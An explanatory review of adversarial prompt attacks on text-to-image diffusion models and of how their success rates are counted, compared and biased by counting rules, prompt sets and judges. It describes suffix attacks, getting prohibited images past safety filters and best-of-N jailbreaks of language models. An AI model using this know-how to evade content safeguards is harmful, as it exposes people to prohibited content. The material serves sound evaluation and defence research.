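# What explains attack success rates against text-to-image diffusion models, and how to measure and compare them

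## How text-to-image models are attacked and what a success rate counts

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. An adversarial attack on such a model changes the prompt so that the model generates a picture the attacker wants and the user or operator does not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that count as successes under a stated rule. Evaluators use it to compare attacks, models and defences, but two papers can report very different rates for much the same behaviour because their rules differ.

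*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that most attacks and defences were built on Stable Diffusion, a family of models with openly available weights.

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) give a harmless example in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*. They tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a horse for the prompt "a swan swimming in a lake", and a swan for "a horse swimming in a lake". To each prompt they appended an adversarial suffix, here five tokens that a search algorithm had picked. In the first attack, the swan sentence is the input prompt, the text the attack starts from, and the horse sentence is the target prompt, which describes the image the attacker wants. None of ten suffixes turned the swan into a horse, while nine of ten turned the horse into a swan.

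### From the prompt to the picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. Removing noise from millions of pixels takes a lot of computation, so the model works on a smaller, compressed version of the image, called the latent. An autoencoder's encoder compresses images into latents during training, and its decoder turns latents back into images.

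A tokeniser first cuts the swan sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, and padding fills any unused places. Each CLIP vector typically has 768 numbers, so the sentence becomes a block of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. The later stages get all their information about the prompt from this block.

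Generation starts from a latent of pure Gaussian noise, set by a number called the seed. At each step, a denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, and a rule called the sampler removes some of it. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) ran 25 steps per image in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*.

The text enters the denoising network through cross-attention. Each location in the latent supplies a query Q, and each text vector supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

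softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words, each location compares its query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the correspondingly weighted mix of values. A patch of lake whose query fits the key for "swan" takes in mostly what the "swan" vector has to offer.

One more setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning information, by randomly leaving that information out. At each step of generation the network then makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler uses

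ε = ε(no prompt) + α · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)].

At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula with a weight w, where α = 1 + w, so a guidance scale of 7.5 in one paper is a weight of 6.5 in another. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted the method. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

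The text vectors for the swan sentence are the same on every run, but the starting noise changes unless the user fixes the seed, so one prompt can give many different pictures. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, therefore showed attacked and unattacked images side by side at the same seed, so that any difference between them comes from the prompt. One matched pair cannot give a success rate, because a single horse on the lake proves only that the altered prompt can produce a horse. Zhang, Wang and Liu therefore generated ten images per prompt and target. Ho and Salimans found that raising the guidance scale improves individual images but reduces the variety among them, so the scale probably affects how much ten images from one prompt vary.

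An attack on the text vectors affects the image because the denoising network has no other record of what the user asked for. The network attends to all 77 positions, including those where the suffix has replaced padding. Shahgir and colleagues search for suffixes that move the whole block of vectors closer to that of the horse sentence and away from that of the swan sentence. The search needs no images. If the vectors get close enough to those of the horse sentence, the denoising network receives nearly the same input as it would from an open request for a horse. Guidance then amplifies the shift at every step.

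The effect can appear very early. Zhang, Wang and Liu inspected successful prompts with a one-token suffix, using the first attention map of the first denoising step, which shows where the text and the noise interact. In 83.6% of cases, they could already recognise the object that the finished image would contain. They examined only successes, so the figure doesn't measure how often an object's outline appears in the map but the object is missing from the finished image.

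It is less settled how much of the weakness lies in the text encoder. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu locate the root there, and *CAHS-Attack* (2025) likewise traces it to the fragility of CLIP. However, *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) reports an experiment in which Du, Li and colleagues encoded a prompt about a mountain and a prompt about a peafowl separately, then joined the vectors, so that neither word could alter the other's vector. The mountain still almost vanished from the image. They attributed this to the denoising stage, where some objects take shape faster than others and form the outline first. The experiment covers only one pair of objects, but it shows that keeping the text vectors separate does not guarantee a faithful image.

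### Three goals of very different difficulty

Attackers on image generators want to remove or spoil what the user asked for, replace it with something specific, or obtain content that the operator prohibits. The table of methods in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) groups prompt attacks in much the same way.

For removal, Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful when an image classifier no longer gave the requested object as its top label. For replacement, Shahgir and colleagues required the image to match the target prompt and to stop matching the input prompt. Applied to the swan on the lake, the two rules come apart quickly:

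| What the image shows | Goal: remove the swan | Goal: replace the swan with a horse |
|---|---|---|
| A horse, no swan | Success | Success |
| An empty lake | Success | Failure |
| A rowing boat | Success | Failure |
| A swan and a horse | Depends on which label the classifier ranks first | Failure |
| A swan | Failure | Failure |

Almost any departure from the swan meets the first goal, while the second requires one particular outcome. Du and colleagues found that random word changes, with no optimisation, were enough to be counted as a success for 79.2% of short prompts, compared with 91.1% for their own method. An attacker who knows nothing about the model could therefore achieve most of the reported success rate.

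Even when the criterion for success is lenient, an attack has to change the image, and changing the prompt may not do that. When Zhuang, Zhang and Liu appended five random characters to their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score, which measures how well image and text match, fell only from 0.277 to 0.271. Their best optimised five-character suffix lowered it to 0.203. Du and colleagues altered words in prompts as short as "a photo of" followed by a class name, which contain much less context to preserve the original meaning.

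An attack built for removal scores very low when it is measured on replacement. Zhang, Wang and Liu ran the method of Du and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured how often it produced one of ten named objects. It did so in 0.5% to 0.8% of images, compared with 0.1% for unaltered prompts. Zhang, Wang and Liu's own method, which aims at the named object, reached 17.9% with suffixes and 25.7% with word substitutions. The low rate should not count against Du and colleagues, because they did not design their method to produce a named object, but it shows that removal and replacement rates are not on a common scale.

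Shahgir and colleagues saw the same difference when they kept the search procedure fixed and restricted the suffix to plain keyboard characters. These suffixes could delete "a young man" from a picture of a snake and a young man, but could not move a bee from a flower to a leaf. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that stray characters can disturb the text vectors without adding information, which would explain why deletion works and replacement fails. This is a reasonable guess, since they give only examples here and no rates.

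The third goal is to produce prohibited content. The attacker usually wants any image in a category, which is a wider target than one particular animal. But a deployed system may also filter prompts and images, and then an attack succeeds only if it gets past those filters and the image shows the prohibited content.

These differences are easy to miss because papers use "targeted" for different goals. "Untargeted" fairly consistently means that any sufficient departure counts as success. "Targeted" means erasing a chosen object in Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, producing a named object or style in Zhang, Wang and Liu, and getting prohibited content past safeguards in the survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. An evaluator who compares three "targeted" success rates may therefore be comparing three different tasks.

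### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt's vectors would change the result. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares prompts on one model, the surrogate, and then uses them on another. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes the same approach for attacks on image classifiers.

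Latent diffusion models blur the first two definitions because they consist of separable parts. Zhang, Wang and Liu call their setting grey-box because the attacker has the public text encoder but treats the denoising network and the decoder as closed. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu assume the same access and never run the image generator during the search, yet the survey classifies their attack as white-box. A threat model, which states the attacker's goals, access, budget and constraints, is more useful if it names the components the attacker can inspect than if it only labels the access white-box, grey-box or black-box.

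*CAHS-Attack* describes most existing attacks on Stable Diffusion as white-box. *DiSCO* (2026) reports that testers have elicited prohibited content with both white-box and black-box access. There is less evidence on whether attacks transfer between models, and it is mixed. Du and colleagues show example images from DALL·E 2 and Midjourney where prompts developed on Stable Diffusion also worked, but the suffixes of Shahgir and colleagues did not transfer even between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

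### The formula and the choices behind it

The formula itself could hardly be simpler:

ASR = number of successes / number of attempts.

This gives 9/10, or 90%, for horse to swan and 0/10 for swan to horse. But each term depends on decisions that the percentage doesn't show.

Papers calculate success rates over different units. Shahgir and colleagues counted suffixes. They generated five images with each suffix and counted the suffix as a success if at least three images matched the target prompt. If nine of ten suffixes succeed, between 27 and 47 of the 50 images match. If none succeed, as many as 20 images could still match, so an attack direction with a 0% success rate could in principle produce its target in two images out of five. Du and colleagues calculated their rate over 1,000 object classes, and other papers use images.

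The success rate depends just as much on the number of tries. For one suffix attack, Zhang, Wang and Liu report 0.179 as the average over all images, 0.298 on a measure that uses the first five images for each prompt and target, and 0.351 on the same measure with ten. The largest figure is nearly double the smallest, although the attack and the model are the same.

Success rates also depend on the prompts. The random word changes reached 79.2% on short prompts but only 41.4% on long ones, where the optimised method still reached 81.2%. Tests on short prompts alone would have given little reason to prefer the optimised attack. Prompts also differ in how reliably the model draws the requested object without any attack. If the model would have failed to draw a swan anyway, its absence would still look like a successful removal.

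A person or a model also has to judge the images. Du and colleagues used a CLIP classifier both to guide their search and to judge its results, so some of the successes they counted may be classifier errors. Shahgir and colleagues used a separate model that judges whether a caption fits an image, which they chose after comparing several candidates with human judgements.

If a filter blocks a prompt, there is no image to judge, and the evaluator can either count the attempt as a failure or leave it out of the denominator. Leaving it out raises the success rate without making the attack any better.

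Even the choice of sampler can affect the success rate. Du and colleagues measured 81.2% with DDIM and 76.5% with DPM-Solver on the same type of long prompt.

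## Deciding what counts as one success

An evaluator who wants to compare two success rates has to know what each one estimates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the percentage in a paper much as a survey statistician would. They use it as an estimate, based on one sample of attacks, of the probability that an attack of this kind succeeds, which nobody observes directly. They wrote about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the output being text.

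Three choices define the success rate that an experiment tries to estimate. The success criterion determines whether any possible output counts as a success. The distribution of goals is the population of requests that the test prompts represent. The attack conditions cover the attacker's access, information and resources, including the number of tries. An experiment only approximates each of these, using a judge for the criterion, a list of prompts for the population, and a test protocol for the conditions. When Shahgir and colleagues swapped the swan and the horse, the criterion was a match with the target sentence, the goals were one-noun swaps in short descriptions, and the conditions included five extra tokens, 100 search steps and access to the text encoder.

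Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and each reported rate must accurately measure its own quantity, which they call measurement validity. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first requirement. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but the comparison no more useful. Measurement validity can fail even when the quantities match, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's.

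A criterion can be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an evaluator could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and then measure it perfectly.

The distribution of goals can distort comparisons between categories of content. If the prompts in one category are harder than those in another, the rates will differ even if the model is equally vulnerable in both. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. They accept comparisons between categories if the prompts in each reflect what users type, because the difference in rates then describes how the system behaves in use.

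The conditions differ in more ways than the number of tries. Some attackers test a suffix on the same prompts they tuned it on, while others test it on new prompts. Some find a separate suffix for each goal, while others look for one suffix that works for all of them. Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If an attacker has three suffixes and each works on a different third of the goals, the Top-1 rate is 100% in the first sense and 33% in the second.

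### Counting rules for images

A paper that generates several pictures per prompt has to turn them into one verdict. The simplest choice is to count every picture separately. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which tests a defence, sets this rate beside a more lenient one. Let b be 1 if a classifier flags image k of prompt i as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With N prompts and K images per prompt, the two rates are

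per image: (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

per prompt: (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ.

The second formula is an any-of-K rate, because the maximum is 1 if any of the K images is unsafe. The evaluation uses ten images for each of 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection for testing the safety mechanisms of image generators. Both rates come from the same 47,030 images, and the per-prompt rate is always at least as high as the other.

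Any-of-K rules are common in work on prohibited content. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports "ASR-4", the share of prompts for which at least one of four images gets past the filters and shows restricted content. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts a success if the prompt passes a text filter and at least one of three images is flagged. Each method in that paper refines its prompts over 20 rounds, so if a success in any round counts, a goal can get up to 60 images.

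Shahgir and colleagues use a stricter rule, requiring at least three of five images to match. They count each of the ten suffixes for a pair of sentences separately.

*Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech* (Shahariar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of attack for harmless word swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but counted successes differently. It generated seven images per suffix and required at least four to match. It ran the search five times for each pair of prompts and counted the pair as a success if at least one run succeeded. This rule is strict about images but lenient about runs. Each pair required 35 images, so the 600 pairs required 21,000.

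To see how much these rules matter, take an attack whose images each show the target with probability 0.30, independently of one another. The chance that at least m of k images succeed is

P(at least m of k) = Σ C(k, j) · 0.3ʲ · 0.7ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of k. For at least three of five, the sum is 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024, or about 0.16. For at least four of seven, it is about 0.13. The any-of-five rate only requires that not all five images fail, so it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Under the combined rule of Shahariar and colleagues, each run succeeds with probability 0.126, and the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.874⁵, or about 0.49.

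The same attack, on the same model and with a perfect judge, can therefore have a success rate of 13% or 83%. The gap also depends on how strong the attack is:

| Counting rule | Chance per image 0.10 | Chance per image 0.30 | Chance per image 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| At least 3 of 5 images | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| At least 4 of 7 images | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
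| Any of 5 images | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Any of 5 runs, each with at least 4 of 7 images | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.998 |

A majority rule lowers the measured success rate of weak attacks and raises that of strong ones, and the effect grows with the number of images. Going from five images to seven lowers the measured rate for an attack with a per-image success rate of 0.30 and raises it for one at 0.60. With 25 images, the attack at 0.30 would pass only about 2% of the time. As the number of images increases further, the measured rate approaches the share of suffixes that produce the target more often than not. That share is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the share of images that show the target.

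The combined rule is even steeper. It gives a success rate near zero at 0.10 and near 100% at 0.60, so a modest improvement in an attack can look like a large one. Converting a rate published under this rule into one under the rule of Shahgir and colleagues requires further data, so the combined rule's 65% for nouns is not directly comparable with their 26%.

### When the attempts are not independent

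This arithmetic assumes that one image's success does not change the next image's chance of success. That is reasonable for a fixed prompt with freshly drawn seeds, because only the random noise differs. It is less reasonable when an evaluator reuses seeds or combines different prompts.

Seeds differ in the kinds of images they produce and in how often those images match the prompt. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a classifier identified which seed had produced an image with over 99.9% accuracy, and certain seeds consistently gave greyscale images or prominent skies. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, without any attack, for four objects of one kind against various backgrounds. With one seed, 14 of 16 images were correct, and with another only 3 were.

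Suppose an evaluator uses the same seven seeds for all five runs of an attack, and those seeds rarely produce images with room for the target object. The runs will then tend to fail together. If they always succeeded or failed together, the combined rule would give 0.13 instead of 0.49, because the other four runs would only repeat the first run's result. Likewise, if the images in a set of five always agreed, the majority rule and the any-of-five rule would both give 0.30.

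Some evidence from newer models indicates that seeds matter less than this suggests. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which improves prompts and does not attack models, compared five seeds on FLUX-dev and Janus-Pro and found only minimal differences in the overall scores. But the scores are averages over more than a thousand prompts, and the paper gives this averaging as one reason for the stability. A seed can raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another without changing the average. The result therefore suggests that seeds have little effect on per-image rates over large prompt sets, but it is much weaker evidence that they have little effect on whether a particular goal counts as met after five images.

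Goals also differ in difficulty, so an evaluator can't rely on the any-of-K formula with an average success rate, even if every seed is fresh. Shahgir and colleagues found an average rate of 26.4% over their 1,000 suffixes. If every pair had that same chance, nine or more successes in ten runs would occur in about one of every 21,000 pairs. They tested only 100 pairs and saw nine successes in ten runs for the pair that turned a horse into a swan, among others.

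The rule for counting a success can change which attack ranks higher. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, while attack B works on every goal with a probability of 0.25 per image. A scores higher on the per-image rate (0.30 to 0.25) and under the three-of-five rule (0.30 to 0.10), but B scores higher under the any-of-five rule (0.76 to 0.30). This reversal occurs even when every image is judged correctly, and testing more goals would not remove it.

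### How 392 tries came to stand against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 paper on language models. In that paper, Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established competitor, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The competitor searched for a suffix over 500 steps, then used the final suffix to generate one response to each harmful request, so 0.31 is a one-shot rate. The other method generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model selected the most promising one, and the judge then assessed that response. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge assess all the responses, the success rates were only modestly higher, so 0.89 is in effect the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds.

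A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If all requests had the same chance, a success rate of 0.56% per response would be enough to produce the 0.89. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't be used to rank the two methods. This doesn't prove that the method that scored 0.89 is weak, since the real chances surely varied from request to request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the competitor 392 tries, using suffixes from the steps of its search.

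They also checked whether the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable. For the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses under each setting. The most important setting was temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words. On the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and moved only at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. On the smaller 7B chat model, the one-shot rate increased more clearly, so the separation between the two rates was less clear for that model.

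The any-of-49 rate can rise while the average one-shot rate hardly changes because it is much more sensitive to small chances of success. At low temperatures, a few requests succeeded often and many had practically no chance. At higher temperatures, many of the successful requests became less reliable, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. But a request whose chance of success rises from 0 to 0.02 adds almost nothing to the average, while its chance of at least one success in 49 tries rises from 0 to 63%.

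If 20 of 100 goals always succeed and 80 never do, the one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 0.20. If each of the 100 goals instead has a 0.20 chance of success, the one-shot rate is still 0.20, but the any-of-49 rate is above 0.999. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as an increase in the entropy of the success chances. The any-of-49 rate rises because the chance of success is spread over more goals. The increase in entropy is therefore not a wider gap between easy and hard goals, which would lower the any-of-K rate if the average stayed the same.

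Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this into a formula. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success, that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that repeated attempts on one goal are independent. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals that are still unmet then shrinks in proportion to

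N^(−α),

where α describes the low end of the distribution. A small α means that many goals have chances very close to zero. With α = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of unmet goals. With α = 0.3, doubling removes only about 19% of them. The average chance alone does not determine α, so two attacks with the same one-shot rate can drift far apart.

Two attack methods can change rank as the number of attempts increases, so the number a tester chooses can determine which one they recommend. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

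These experiments used only language models, but I expect the same pattern with images because the formula doesn't depend on what the model produces. The guidance scale could have a similar effect to temperature, since Ho and Salimans found that a lower scale gives more varied images. Evaluators who compare any-of-K rates at different guidance scales should therefore check the per-image rates too.

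### Matching the rule to the question

The per-image rate, measured on prompts that resemble real requests, is usually the right one for estimating ordinary users' exposure. It estimates how often an image goes wrong when nobody is trying repeatedly. If a service returns four images at once, an any-of-four rate describes a single request better, since the user sees all four. This is a reason to choose K based on the product's design rather than the evaluator's convenience.

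For a persistent attacker, an attack should count as a success if any of K attempts works. Someone who wants one prohibited picture can discard 59 failures and keep the sixtieth, so a majority rule would badly understate the danger. K is hard to choose. It should reflect how much time and money an attacker could spend and how many blocked accounts they could tolerate. A curve showing the success rate at several values of K is more informative than the rate at any single value.

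Large values of K are expensive to test directly. Feng and colleagues propose measuring a smaller number n of attempts per goal, estimating α from the results, and extrapolating:

any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) · (n/N)^α.

In their simulation with 159 goals, 50 attempts per goal gave nearly the same estimates of the distribution as 1,000 did. The method relies on repeated attempts being alike, so it doesn't fit an attack that adapts after failures, such as one that refines its prompt over 20 rounds. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to estimate it again.

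An evaluator comparing the strength of two attacks should give both the same goals, the same judge and the same number of tries. The per-image rate or a majority rule then shows how reliably each suffix works. An any-of-K rate is less useful because it quickly approaches 100% as K grows. With ten images, attacks that have a 30% and a 60% chance of success per image score 97% and more than 99.9%, even though the second is twice as reliable. Any-of-K comparisons also need a control that only resamples the unaltered prompt. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit the attack with successes that came from the extra tries.

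The majority rule suited Shahgir and colleagues because they wanted to know why some swaps are easier than others. They counted every run, and turning a cabin on a mountain into a backpack worked in 90% of runs, while the reverse worked in 20%. If they had counted a pair as a success when any of its ten runs succeeded, both directions would have scored 100%.

To test whether an attack works every time, an evaluation can count a goal as met only if all k attempts succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does for language models. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the expected success rate is the average of pᵏ over the goals. If p is 0.30 for every goal, all five images would succeed for only about 0.2% of goals. This measure is a good test of a claim that an attack is reliable, but it is a poor measure of danger, since one success may be all the attacker needs.

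Evaluators can choose a success rule after generating the images if they keep the verdict on each image, together with its prompt, seed and run. They can then calculate every rate in this section from the same data, up to the number of images they made. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published results seldom allow this. Definitions of ASR were often ambiguous, and the released code often left out the calculation. The logged data was also not detailed enough to reanalyse, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments.

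## Choosing prompts and measuring the rate without an attack

Poorly chosen prompts can make a success rate misleading, so the prompts should represent the goals that the evaluation claims to cover. For a replacement attack, the model must also be able to generate both the input and the target, and the two must look different.

If the model can't draw the target, any attack will fail. If it often fails to draw the input, nobody can tell whether the attack removed the object or the model never drew it. The input and target must also look different enough, and Shahgir and colleagues give "a person in a park" and "a man in a park" as a pair that doesn't. When "person" is the input and "man" is the target, every picture of a man still matches the input, so an attack that must prevent that match can never succeed. When the two are swapped, a judge that checks only for the target would pass nearly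 every picture, even without an attack.

### Hand-made and automatic pairs

Shahgir and colleagues also required the two sentences in each pair to differ by exactly one noun. They wrote 100 such pairs by hand, called HQ-Pairs. Readers might suspect them of choosing pairs that suited their findings, so they built a second set, COCO-Pairs, with a fixed procedure. They took 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and removed the long ones. One program then found the first noun in each caption, and another replaced it with a different noun. Further rules excluded synonyms, pairs where one noun is a kind of the other, and nouns that nobody can picture. From the remaining 2,093 pairs, they sampled 500 and used each in both directions, giving 1,000 ordered pairs.

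The rules allow "Herd of zebras ..." to be paired with "Images of zebras ...". The first noun in the caption is "herd", so the procedure changed that word and kept "zebras". A synonym check wouldn't reject the pair, because "herd" and "images" aren't synonyms, but both sentences describe a picture of zebras.

To find out whether the model could draw the sentences, Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 images for each one without a suffix. The share of images that match is the base success rate (BSR):

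BSR = matching images / images generated from the direct request.

The average BSR was 0.82 for targets in HQ-Pairs and 0.698 for those in COCO-Pairs. Shahgir and colleagues call a BSR of 0.9 or more high. Only 58 of the 100 targets in HQ-Pairs reach it, and fewer than half of those in COCO-Pairs do. So even HQ-Pairs, which was made by hand, often fails to meet the requirement that the model draw both sentences reliably. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not consistently draw "a dragon guarding a treasure".

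With the same settings, model and judge, the same attack succeeded in 26.4% of runs on HQ-Pairs and 18.9% on COCO-Pairs. Apart from sampling error, the difference comes from the prompts. If two papers had reported these figures for two different attacks, a reader could easily have concluded that the first attack was better.

### What annotators found in I2P

Prompt sets for prohibited content can have the more basic fault that many of the prompts don't ask for anything prohibited. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) had people relabel all 4,703 prompts in I2P. According to the paper's supplement, five annotators worked independently, and a label needed at least three votes. If no label had a majority, they discussed the prompt until they agreed.

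They judged 1,708 prompts (36.3%) to be safe or irrelevant and moved another 1,651 (35.1%) to copyright infringement, a category absent from the original labels. The share labelled as sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labelled as harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1% (six prompts). Only about 18% of the prompts ended up in one of the original harm categories.

Other prompt sets had the same problem as I2P. Jin and colleagues relabelled 8,797 prompts from seven sources and found 36.8% of them safe or irrelevant. Safe or irrelevant prompts made up 371 of the 500 from the message board 4chan, but none of the 300 that language models had written as unsafe test prompts.

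These labels describe a prompt's wording, not the images it produces. A harmlessly worded prompt can still produce an unsafe image, so an evaluator who wants to know how often ordinary requests do this should keep these prompts in the test set. They are unsuitable for testing whether an attack gets a prohibited request fulfilled, because they contain no such request.

Harmless prompts can lower or raise a success rate, depending on how success is judged. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of the prompts that request something prohibited. If 36.3% of the set is harmless and the judge correctly marks every image from those prompts as a failure, the measured rate is 0.637 × 0.60, or 38%. If the judge also doesn't count copyright violations, only 28.6% of the prompts can succeed, and the rate drops to 17%.

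Now suppose the evaluator reports a bypass rate, the share of prompts that pass all filters, whatever the image shows. Harmless prompts should pass without an attack. If all of them do, and the attack gets 20% of the rest through, the bypass rate is 0.363 + 0.637 × 0.20, or 49%, most of which comes from harmless prompts that the filters correctly let through.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the upward error in an earlier study of language models. Its 160 "harmful" prompts had one-shot success rates of 0.31 to 0.52 without any attack, depending on the model, and 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten prompts on political activities a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The study had reported attack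 success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that the models broke an explicit ban, but rates measured with these prompts can't support that conclusion.

Jin and colleagues drew 400 prompts from the relabelled data for their own attack tests. They left out copyright because annotators would have had trouble checking the judge's verdicts on it.

### Selecting prompts by the images they produce

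Another remedy is to generate images from every candidate prompt and keep only the prompts that produce the intended content. To build *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 12,251 prompts. They used GPT-4o to rewrite unclear wording, removed near-duplicates, and had both GPT-4o and people assign categories. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and manually removed prompts whose images lacked the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. In their comparison, 74.1% of the images from these prompts showed risky content, compared with 32.0% for I2P.

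Other researchers have filtered prompts in similar ways. Six-CD, an earlier benchmark, includes a prompt only if at least four of five images were unsafe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports tests on 220 I2P prompts sampled from cases where a filter had already flagged the image.

Filtering removes goals that no attack could meet, but it also lets in some prompts by luck. A prompt that produces an unsafe image half the time has a 19% chance of passing a test that requires at least four unsafe images out of five. If it passes, its measured rate is at least 80%, but its average on new seeds will still be 50%. Evaluators should therefore measure the no-attack rate on new images rather than the ones used for selection.

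The filter also favours prompts that work on the models used for filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on their final set and counted a prompt as successful if either of two images was risky. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average success rate, 0.923. They concluded that more capable models tend to be riskier, but they had chosen the prompts partly because those prompts worked on Stable Diffusion 3. The filtering can't be the whole explanation, since HiDream, which wasn't used for filtering, came second with 0.903. Still, an evaluator comparing models should filter with either all of them or none.

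*InGuard* (2026) introduced RevGen, a set of 10,000 prompts chosen without regard to the images they produce. The prompts are descriptions of internet pictures, written by a model that can read images. Suitable pictures of copyrighted characters were scarce, so a language model inserted those characters into ordinary prompts. The set also includes harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones, such as a prompt for a blue robot animal that resembles a protected character. For pornographic prompts from several sets, *InGuard* reports the share of images from five recent models that an automatic judge flagged, with one image per prompt. One of these sets, T2ISafety, is a benchmark that also covers bias and privacy.

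| Prompt set | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | InternVL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 16.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| T2ISafety | 16.0% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Six-CD | 46.3% | 26.1% | 55.3% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| RevGen | 64.1% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 47.1% |

Without an attack, the rate on Qwen-Image-2512 is 4% with one prompt set and 52% with another. The prompt set also affects which model has the highest rate. Z-Image-Turbo has the highest on I2P and HunyuanImage-2.1 on the other three sets, although the gap on I2P is less than four percentage points and could be noise. The judge flagged at most 3.2% of images from any group of harmless RevGen prompts, so the high rates aren't simply due to it flagging everything.

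RevGen and T2I-RiskyPrompt do much to fix the problem of prompts that request nothing prohibited, but they are weaker at representing what users ask for. GPT-4o rewrote the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts, and the RevGen prompts describe pictures found online, so neither set shows how often people type such requests. I2P is more representative because its prompts come from Lexica, a site that shows users' prompts with their images. Neither RevGen nor T2I-RiskyPrompt contains pairs of input and target sentences, so they don't replace HQ-Pairs for studying object swaps.

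### Two rates to measure without an attack

Even a well-chosen prompt set needs two controls. The BSR is how often the target prompt, "a horse swimming in a lake", produces a horse. The no-attack rate is how often the original prompt, "a swan swimming in a lake", produces a horse anyway. The no-attack rate has to use the same number of tries, success rule and judge as the attack.

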